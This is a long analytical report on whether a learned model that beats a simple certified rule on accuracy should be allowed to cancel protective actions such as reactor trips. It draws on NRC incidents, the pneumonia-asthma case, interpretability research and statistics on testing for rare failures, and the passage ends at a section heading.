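# Trustworthiness versus accuracy in AI systems that can veto safety decisions

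## Safety vetoes, accuracy and trustworthiness: the basic terms

A safety veto is the authority to stop an action, or to cancel a protective one, without anyone else's consent. Engineers have long given this authority to machines in nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. These machines mostly use simple rules, such as a threshold, an interlock or an equation with a few constants. A model trained on data can be right more often than such a rule. Whether it should be allowed to overrule the rule depends on its accuracy and its trustworthiness, which are easy to confuse.

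A reactor shutdown rule makes the problem concrete. Pressurised-water reactors of Westinghouse design have an automatic shutdown, or trip, with the name "overtemperature delta-T". It exists to stop the reactor before a film of steam covers the fuel rods and keeps their heat from passing into the water. The rule's main input is the difference in temperature (ΔT) between the water leaving the reactor vessel and the water entering it. That difference is nearly proportional to core power, as a document from the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains, so it serves as a measure of power. A circuit continuously computes a limit for ΔT. Without the terms that correct for time delays, the limit has this form:

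ΔT limit = ΔT at full power × [K1 − K2 × (T − T₀) + K3 × (P − P₀) − f(flux distribution)]

T is the average coolant temperature, P is the pressure, T₀ and P₀ are their reference values, and f is a penalty for an uneven distribution of neutrons in the core. Hotter water lowers the limit and higher pressure raises it. Each coolant loop has its own circuit, and the reactor trips when two or more channels exceed their limits, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991).

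Suppose a trained model receives the same instrument readings as the rule and, on years of plant records, has been right more often. The rule now triggers a trip, but the model predicts that the core is in no danger and that the shutdown will needlessly stop generation for days. Should the model be able to cancel the trip?

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance for its reviewers, *Appendix 7.1-B Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std 279* (2015), calls for proof that no control system can prevent a protection system from acting properly. It also calls for "seal-in" features, which carry a protective action through to completion once it has begun. An operator may use an operating bypass to keep an unnecessary protective action from starting, but the bypass must come off automatically, without operator action. A model inside the protection system, rather than the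 control system, would have to meet the protection system's own requirements.

### Two directions of a veto and two kinds of failure

A veto can stop a risky action. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that flies under AI control and is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system detects any breach, and a conventional guidance system then takes over. A veto can also cancel a protective action, and the reactor case concerns this second kind.

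Protective systems also fail in two ways. A failure of omission occurs when protective action is needed but does not happen. At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, both trip breakers failed to open when signalled on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February, and operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, according to the NRC's *Issue 75*. The NRC traced the failures to relays worn because of improper maintenance. Because one weakness disabled both breakers, this was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or condition defeats several supposedly separate safeguards together.

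In a failure of commission, the protective action happens when it isn't needed. The NRC wants one margin between normal operation and the trip point, so that needless trips are unlikely, and a second margin between the trip point and the safety limit, so that protection starts in time. Designers trade the two failures against each other when they set the trip point, because moving it widens one margin and narrows the other.

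The direction of a veto determines which of these failures it can affect. A model that can only cancel trips prevents a commission when it cancels correctly and creates an omission when it cancels wrongly. It cannot prevent an omission, because where the rule has triggered no trip there is nothing to cancel. A model that can only add trips may catch dangers that the rule misses, but its mistakes cause needless shutdowns. The same model might be fit for one of these powers and not the other, and we could not tell which from its overall accuracy.

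How much harm each failure does depends on whether the system has a safe state it can enter. A reactor usually has one. US regulations, in the eCFR, refer to the capability to shut the reactor down and keep it "in a safe shutdown condition", and the NRC expects trip functions to fail in the tripped state, so that a loss of power shuts the reactor down. A needless trip then costs money and causes some wear, while a missed trip can destroy the core. Railways have a similar safe state, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a failed train that comes to a halt as a safe failure.

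An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its crew and systems have to keep it safe until it lands. Under the regulatory language for airliners that Bloomfield and Rushby quote, a failure is catastrophic if it would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". A needless dive near the ground can kill everyone aboard, so a failure of commission (acting when no action is needed) is no longer the less harmful kind, and the case for authority to cancel a mistaken protective action is much stronger. The safe failure also varies within a reactor. For many of the systems that respond to a serious accident, the safe failure under the NRC guidance is to leave the component as it is, presumably because neither position of a valve is right in every accident.

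### Measures, models and evidence

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, predictions match the truth, averaged over a stated set of cases. A model that classifies 9,990 of 10,000 recorded plant events correctly has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, whether its ten errors are needless trips or missed ones. *From Intent to Action* (2026) shows this limitation in tests of language models that decide whether to carry out a driver's spoken commands. A model with higher overall agreement could still execute requests it should have refused or checked first, and a model could reduce its dangerous executions by refusing indiscriminately.

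Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand events a 1 per cent chance of real danger, about ten of them will be dangerous. A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless for distinguishing dangerous events from safe ones, for example if it gives every event the long-run average probability.

Probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The occasion is drawn from the operational profile, which is the range of situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. A shutdown system with a value of 0.001 fails to trip the reactor about once in every thousand times a trip is needed. Hours when no trip is needed do not count towards this figure, though they may dominate an accuracy score. A device that never trips is right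 in almost every hour of a reactor's life but has a probability of failure on demand of 1.

All three measures depend on the cases used to calculate them. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and the cases it meets in use. It occurs, for example, when a model learns from a reactor core with one type of fuel and the plant then loads another. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns against trusting a learned model on inputs its training data does not cover, and adds that existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. Coverage is itself hard to define for images and other data with very many dimensions, because every input lies far from every other.

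A certified simple model is a rule, table or equation that people can examine in full and that a regulator has accepted for a stated use. The ΔT limit is an example, and it shows that simple rules can fail too. In July 1991, engineers at the McGuire plant in North Carolina found that an amplifier gain was too high while they were rescaling the trip for a new fuel load. The circuit had to work up to 630°F, but the temperature signal saturated above about 597°F, so the limit stopped falling as the water grew hotter. With K2 at 0.0222 per degree, each further degree should have lowered the limit by about 2.2 per cent of the full-power temperature difference. The NRC notice dates the fault to 1983, when the owner changed the constants for a new type of fuel. A later NRC notice lists the same problem at the Catawba, Byron and Braidwood plants.

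A protection that the regulator had accepted ran in a degraded state for eight years without anyone noticing. Its simplicity had not prevented the fault, but it meant that once engineers looked, they could trace the fault to one setting, state the temperatures at which it mattered, and fix it by replacing resistors. They replaced them two days after the company told the NRC.

A learned surrogate is a model trained on data to imitate a slower simulation, a large table or an experiment. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles of the SAFARI-1 Research Reactor* (2026) describes something close to this, an earlier neural network trained on neutron flux profiles from a core simulator. Such a network can reproduce the simulator's errors and add its own.

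Assurance means justifying a claim about a system's failures with evidence and argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the claim must include a bound, for example that a certain harmful behaviour occurs no more than once in a million demands. An assurance case is the structured document that links the claim to its evidence. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. A case for the ΔT trip might support the claim "the reactor shuts down before steam covers the fuel" with several smaller ones. One of them would be that the limit keeps falling up to 630°F, which the McGuire fault made false.

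### Guarding the AI or assuring it

In a 2024 report, revised in June 2025, Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI contrast two ways of obtaining assurance for a system that contains AI.

The approach Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective comes from the engineering of flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. Its traditional first strategy is fault avoidance, in which engineers understand the design well enough to justify the claim that it contains few or no faults. Testing supports that understanding but cannot replace it where failures must be very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby consider fault avoidance infeasible at present for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experimenting on a finite set of examples and cannot follow its inner workings in enough detail. They therefore rely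 on fault tolerance. Simpler systems, some conventional enough to assure by ordinary methods, guard the AI component and intervene when a check fails. One example is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can replace an untrusted component with a safe fallback.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's "trustworthiness" perspective, assurance of the AI itself rests on careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. In practice, the two perspectives differ in how much an assurance case relies on the AI component behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum from no reliance, where the guard must support the whole claim, to full reliance, where no guard is needed. They accept that both perspectives have merit when applied well, partly because some guards themselves need machine learning to perceive the world.

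Bloomfield and Rushby take a stricter position in their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They recast the contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI" and write that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide "little credible assurance". The two-page position paper gives reasons for this view but no measurements. The reasons are serious, but they apply most strongly to large opaque networks in open environments. The paper does not separately consider small networks with a handful of inputs.

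The two men admit that the vocabulary is awkward, because their field treats "trustworthiness" and "dependability" as synonyms. They used "trustworthiness" for the opposing view because it needed a name. From here on, this report uses the word in the wider sense of justified reliance. A system is trustworthy when there is good evidence that its dangerous failures stay below a stated bound in its conditions of use. The evidence may come from a guard, from analysis of the AI component or from both, so a mediocre predictor behind a good guard can be part of a trustworthy system.

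### The thesis and its two rivals

The thesis to be tested is that a predictor should not be allowed to cancel a protective action just because it is more accurate than the simpler system that ordered it. There must also be evidence that the predictor's dangerous failures stay within a known limit in the conditions where it will be used. Without that evidence, the decision stays with the simpler system, even if that system is wrong more often.

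Many economists and decision theorists would object that the system with the lowest expected harm should decide. They would multiply the frequency of each kind of failure by its severity, add up the products for each candidate, and choose the candidate with the smallest total. Demanding more evidence than that also harms people if a better predictor goes unused in the meantime. The National Academies make the related point that no system is free of risk and that a society loses innovation when it tolerates too little risk.

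This objection seems right when the frequencies are known, and the thesis then adds little. The dispute is over what to do when the frequency of the model's worst failure is a guess. Defenders of the simple rule would say that a guess should not replace a bound. Their opponents can point to McGuire, where the accepted rule's reliability had also been a guess for eight years and no one knew it.

A second group of opponents accepts the demand for evidence and holds that learned components can meet it directly. Bloomfield and Rushby call the current proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. The National Academies observe that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They consider this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", which leaves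 open whether adding mathematical proof, narrow conditions of use and disciplined development could bridge it.

Regulated industries have not settled the matter either. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating mission-critical engineering, reports that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for learned components in aviation, which builds independent verification into the lifecycle. The paper also reports that the NRC, in a 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models in the most safety-critical roles. If direct assurance works for a component, the thesis gives no reason to deny that component a veto.

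## Why higher average accuracy does not decide who holds the veto

Suppose a plant's records contain 10,000 situations, of which 10 were hazardous. A simple rule raises an alarm in all 10, but also in 500 safe situations. A learned model misses one hazard (a failure of omission) and raises only 20 false alarms (failures of commission). The rule makes 500 errors, so it is 95.00 per cent accurate, while the model makes 21 and is 99.79 per cent accurate.

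False alarms and misses rarely do equal harm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does C units. Over these records, the rule does 500 units of harm and the model does C + 20, so the rule is better whenever C exceeds 480. If the unit is one needless shutdown, the rule is better when a missed hazard does more harm than 480 needless shutdowns.

| System | Missed hazards | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
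|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0 | 500 | 95.00% | 500 |
| Learned model | 1 | 20 | 99.79% | C + 20 |
| Device that never raises an alarm | 10 | 0 | 99.90% | 10C |
| Simple rule that also misses one hazard | 1 | 500 | 94.99% | C + 500 |

The device that never raises an alarm has the highest accuracy in the table, so awarding the veto on accuracy alone would mean choosing that device over the learned model.

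The last row changes only one figure, so that the rule also misses one hazard. The model's total is then 480 units lower whatever the value of C, and there is no longer a case for the rule. More generally, let r and m be the probabilities that the rule and the model miss a hazard. Over 10 hazards, the model is expected to miss 10(m − r) more than the rule, but it raises 480 fewer false alarms. The rule is therefore better only when (m − r) × C is greater than 48. This condition does not depend on simplicity, so the argument does not favour simple systems as such. A simple rule should hold the veto only if it misses fewer hazards, or if there is better evidence about how many it misses.

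### Expected harm in place of accuracy

The economists are right that accuracy is a bad score in this example, because it treats C as 1. If engineers compare expected harm instead, the supposed conflict between the better predictor and the safer one disappears. They can also tune the model with C in mind. Suppose they lower its alarm threshold until it catches the tenth hazard, and its false alarms rise from 20 to 200. Its expected harm is then 200 units, compared with 500 for the rule, so the model is both the better predictor and the safer one.

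But the engineers have to estimate r and m, and they have the most evidence about the less harmful error, false alarms. They can estimate false alarms from 9,990 safe situations, but misses from only 10 hazards. A rule that misses one hazard in ten on average would still catch all ten about 35 per cent of the time, so the engineers cannot rule out from these records that the rule and the original model are equally likely to miss a hazard (the next section covers what tests can establish about such rates).

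A decision theorist can still calculate the expected harm by starting from an assumption about the miss rates and updating it on the records. She might start as if she had already seen each system miss one of two hazards. After the ten real hazards, her estimated miss rates are 1/12 for the rule and 2/12 for the original model, and the rule is better when C exceeds 576. If she starts instead as if she had seen each system miss one of 100 hazards, her estimates are 1/110 and 2/110, and the rule is better only when C exceeds 5,280. If a miss does 2,000 units of harm, the rule is better under the first assumption and the model is better under the second. Ten hazards are too few to show which assumption is better.

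An expected-harm calculation always gives an answer, but where hazards are rare, that answer may come mostly from the starting assumption. A careful calculation therefore includes seeking better evidence about missed hazards, for example through further tests or an analysis of the design. The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events". They also advise that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

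The comparison also depends on how often hazards occur. If hazards are ten times rarer in use than in the records, the rule is better only when C exceeds about 4,800, which favours the model. A correct calculation therefore requires the operational profile as well as the miss rates.

### Which cases an error rate describes

Even a well-measured error rate may be the wrong one for a particular decision, because every situation belongs to many classes and a system's error rate can differ between them. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference class problem.

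Suppose 8 of the 10 hazards arose at full power and 2 during start-up, and the model missed one of the start-up hazards. Its miss rate is 1 in 10 overall, 0 in 8 at full power and 1 in 2 during start-up. An operator starting the reactor has reason to prefer the start-up figure because those cases are most like hers, but it rests on two events. Narrowing the class further makes the cases more like hers but leaves less evidence. If she counts only start-ups with a new type of fuel, she may find no hazards on record. Statisticians can pool information across classes, but only by assuming something about how alike the classes are.

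For a model that can cancel alarms, the most relevant cases are those where it disagrees with the rule. The model classifies 9,971 of the 10,000 situations as safe, and one of those is hazardous. But it can cancel an alarm only when the rule has raised one. If all of the model's 20 false alarms are among the rule's 500 false alarms, the model would cancel 481 alarms, one of them real. The risk in each cancellation is then 1 in 481, about 21 times the risk suggested by the model's record over all the situations it calls safe. Cancelling these alarms would save 480 units and lose C, the same trade as before.

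A large number of easy cases hides this. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warns in the slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that adding "obvious" cases inflates measured performance. If the plant's records included another 90,000 idle hours, all of which both systems classified correctly, the rule's accuracy would rise from 95.00 to 99.50 per cent and the model's from 99.79 to 99.979 per cent, though neither system would have changed.

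Engineers also cannot rely on a detector to flag cases from an untested class. The National Academies point out that such detectors depend on the training data already varying in every important direction. No one can check this before deployment.

### The pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical project from the 1990s that shows how a model can predict well on the recorded cases and still be dangerous to act on. Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a study of whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

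Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On a second dataset, the networks' advantage in AUC was only about 0.02.

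The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. They also often sought care sooner, according to slides by Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*.

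The rule predicted well because hospitals had given the asthmatic patients in the test data the same intensive treatment, so a test on those data could only confirm it. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their risk low. This is a practical case of the reference class problem, because the records described asthmatic patients who had received intensive treatment, while the hospital had to decide about patients whose treatment it had not yet chosen.

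Weighting some errors more heavily than others would not have solved this. The rule learner had apparently already done so, since the 1995 paper that Caruana and colleagues cite for it is about learning with misclassification costs. A model will rate asthmatic patients as low-risk if few of them died in its data, however heavily it penalises missed deaths.

The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the neural networks had found it too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The researchers decided to use only intelligible models, such as logistic regression.

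Logistic regression had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, but the model was simple enough that the researchers could correct the error by changing one weight. A simple design had also made the fault at McGuire easy to repair.

In the 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

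g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g converts a probability into a score, and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be shown as a heat map. A doctor can inspect and edit every term. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression.

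It learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

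The evidence has gaps. The 2015 paper treats it as certain that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, but Caruana wrote "probably" two years later, and both claims are inferences. No patient went home on a network's advice. The paper also doesn't report what patients might have lost through the choice of a weaker model, which was much weaker on the first dataset. The case shows that a model can pass a fair test and still be unfit for its intended decision, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

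Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is what the records describe.

### Reliabilism and the single case

The pneumonia researchers rejected the networks because nobody could understand them. In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can have good reason to believe the results of a computation that no one can follow. They write about computer simulations, but they think much of the argument extends to other uses of computers.

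Durán and Formanek call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Many computations are opaque to everyone because they have too many steps for anyone to survey. Durán and Formanek respond with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. After an espresso machine makes a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable than if it is unreliable and made the first cup well by luck.

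Durán and Formanek treat a run of past successes as only one of four grounds for calling a simulation reliable. The others are verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, and expert knowledge. As an example of agreement, they cite two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one tracking individual people and the other whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model's estimate of the share of people infected was 5 to 10 per cent higher. Durán and Formanek infer that people can trust the timing. They also require reasons for thinking that each method of checking is reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

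Their account seems right that opacity alone does not prevent justified belief. People rely on many processes they cannot inspect. But "reliable" here means usually right, and the learned model easily meets that standard in the 10,000 cases. Even when it disagrees with the rule, its verdict of "safe" is correct 480 times in 481.

That record may well justify the belief that the reactor is safe in one high-stakes case, but it is not enough to justify cancelling the trip. That decision also depends on C, the harm from being wrong, which the definition of computational reliabilism does not include. An operator can reasonably believe that the core is in no danger and still let the reactor shut down. Some philosophers go further and hold that high stakes raise the amount of evidence a person needs for the belief itself.

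A company with many plants makes many such decisions, so it can reasonably judge the model by its average accuracy if the model's failures are independent. If the model misses the same hazard at every plant, those decisions are closer to a single gamble.

Durán and Formanek's account allows for a stricter test than high average accuracy. They quote a description of validation as checking whether a model's estimated accuracy meets the stated requirement in the conditions of intended use. They also warn that a method with a good history in one domain may be unreliable in another. The pneumonia networks did not meet that standard, because the researchers had tested them on patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. Durán and Formanek would disagree with the pneumonia researchers about a network that had passed the right test but remained opaque.

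### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The conflict between trustworthiness and accuracy does not arise if a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that this is common for tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient or credit records) and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the columns are meaningful and well prepared, she finds little difference in performance between much simpler models and neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees).

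One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary questionnaire-based score with more than 130 inputs that the US justice system uses to predict whether a person will be arrested again. A three-rule list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is weaker evidence than it seems that simple rules can match a powerful learned model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin notes.

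A 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO was a better test of her claim, with data on about 10,000 loan applicants. Rudin reports an accuracy of 73.8 per cent for her team's additive model and 73 per cent for the best black box. An even simpler entry from IBM, with six questions, performed worse. Its accuracy was only slightly lower, at 71.8 per cent, but its AUC was 0.62, against 0.806 for her team's model.

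Complexity can also cause errors outside the model. COMPAS depends on people entering answers by hand. Rudin calculates that a form with 137 entries and a 1 per cent error rate per entry has a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. A test on clean data would not count those mistakes.

She begins explaining these results with what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable on a given dataset. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason the set is often large. When outcomes are partly random, a complex model tends to fit the randomness and does worse on new data. Analysts therefore use simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

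The same reasoning limits the claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin says the effect may be weaker in problems without noise, where the inputs determine the answer. In image recognition, for example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also says that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct.

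Many learned surrogates imitate deterministic simulations, which always give the same output for the same input, so the data they learn from contain little or no noise. Rudin's argument therefore gives less reason to expect a simple model to match a complex one's accuracy for a reactor code than for a credit score.

Rudin's critics mostly dispute how broadly her claim applies. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, agrees that complicated models are not always more accurate, but says they can be when the underlying function is complex and the data are plentiful and well spread. A later review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), cites a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate, though the penalty for using an interpretable model was limited. It also cites a study of policy decisions that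 found no direct trade-off. However, that study did not find interpretable models to be inherently more explainable, which challenges Rudin on a different point.

Recent tests suggest that how far simple models trail complex ones in accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and on which simple model one picks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974, a gap that would rule out logistic regression for almost any purpose. A decision tree scored 0.932 on that second dataset, and the paper's own interpretable neural network scored 0.955. On a third dataset, the network trailed XGBoost by 0.064. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16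 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built by boosting and methods that search for short equations did best at predicting numbers.

Opaque models have since improved. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models, which are networks pre-trained for use on many different tables, are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification tasks, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tests the newer TabPFN-3 on eight mostly clinical datasets and finds that the advantage is not universal. TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes data (0.842 to 0.828) but lower on the MIMIC data (0.792 to 0.819). All of these comparisons are between opaque models, so they show how accurate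 a readable model would now have to be to match them, but give little evidence about whether one can.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark that does include readable models, tests 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. The best results come from ensembles of different models, which are presumably among the hardest systems to inspect. But the benchmark leaves out distribution shift and data generated by deterministic functions, so its rankings cannot show what happens when a plant changes its fuel, or how well a simple model could imitate a reactor code.

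Rudin seems right that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable, and developers should have to look for an interpretable alternative before they claim that none exists. She proposes that regulators bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists, which would be very hard. Her weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, would be much less burdensome and would expose many unnecessary black boxes.

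Even equal accuracy would not settle who should hold the veto. Models in the same Rashomon set can make different predictions in individual cases, so they can make different errors. Of two models that each make 21 errors in the 10,000 situations, one might miss one hazard and raise 20 false alarms, while the other might miss all ten hazards and raise 11 false alarms. Both are 99.79 per cent accurate, but if a missed hazard is C times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is C + 20 for the first and 10C + 11 for the second. A readable model that is as accurate as a black box must therefore also match it on missed hazards before replacing it.

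## What testing alone can establish about rare failures

Ten recorded hazards were too few to show whether the simple rule or the learned model misses more of them. Engineers can run more tests, and they can calculate in advance how many they need. Suppose a system has a probability of failure on demand of p, and they test it on n independent demands that represent its real use. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so the engineers look for the value of p at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5 per cent:

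(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

The rule missed none of the ten hazards, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 26 per cent on its failure probability. It might therefore still miss about one hazard in four. The model missed one of the ten, so its limit is 39 per cent.

| Failure probability to rule out | Demands needed if none fails | Demands needed if one fails |
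|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed when failures occur "astronomical". That seems too strong for modest claims, since a single failure raises the number by only about 60 per cent.

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such test programmes. Concluding that the system has a 95 per cent probability of being better than the limit requires a starting belief about p, because that is a Bayesian statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either.

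Engineers can run this many tests for a reactor trip, since a rig that runs one demand in ten minutes would get through 30,000 in about seven months. Testing cars takes much longer. Slides by Strigini (2021) cite a calculation by the research organisation RAND that showing a rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 275 million miles of driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A million miles without a fatality would be almost no evidence that a car meets this rate, because a car that killed someone every 10 million miles would pass the same test nine times in ten.

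### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Airliners have a much stricter target. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which implies a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system that just met it would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

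Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that engineers would have to test for about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. Their figure rests on a prediction from Littlewood and Strigini, who assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. They start from a belief that treats all values of λ as equally plausible and update it on t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving t more hours is then:

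t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so after a billion failure-free hours, an observer with no other information should give even odds of another billion.

The 95 per cent limit requires a longer test. On the same assumptions, the probability that λ is greater than some value L is e^(−L × t₀), which falls to 5 per cent when L is about 3/t₀. A billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years, therefore give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹, three times the target, and only a 63 per cent probability that the system meets the target. Raising that probability to 95 per cent would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A 95 per cent chance of no failure in the next billion hours would require 19 billion failure-free hours, or more than two million years.

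In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli take a system that meets its target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, and calculate how long engineers would wait to see it fail. On average, one copy would run for about 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies running at once would produce their first failure after about 114 years. A test that stopped at the first failure would also miss many bad systems. If engineers set it to reject a good system only 5 per cent of the time, it would accept a system ten times worse more than half the time.

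Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 time units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. The testing time behind these estimates grew even faster, from 22 times the mean to 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

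### Conditions for a valid test

A clean record supports the 3/n limit only if the tests resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to draw the tests at random from an accurate operational profile and run them in conditions that reproduce the real environment. If start-ups account for 20 per cent of real demands and the tests contain none, the system could fail on every start-up and so have a failure probability of 20 per cent, however many tests it passes.

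A person or program must also judge each outcome correctly. A judge that overlooks half of all failures raises the limit from 3/n to 6/n. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, no number of tests can limit how often that kind occurs. Engineers usually take the right answers from the system's requirements, which may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its specification. They trace the failures to poorly validated requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A judge that relied on those requirements would probably have passed the software.

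The tests must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that an assessor who assumes independence can end up with the most optimistic confidence her beliefs allow. If she admits some doubt about independence, her worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero as clean results accumulate, probably because a very long clean record may also mean that the tests keep repeating one another. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this fall does not happen if she thinks the system may contain no faults.

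### Retraining and new conditions

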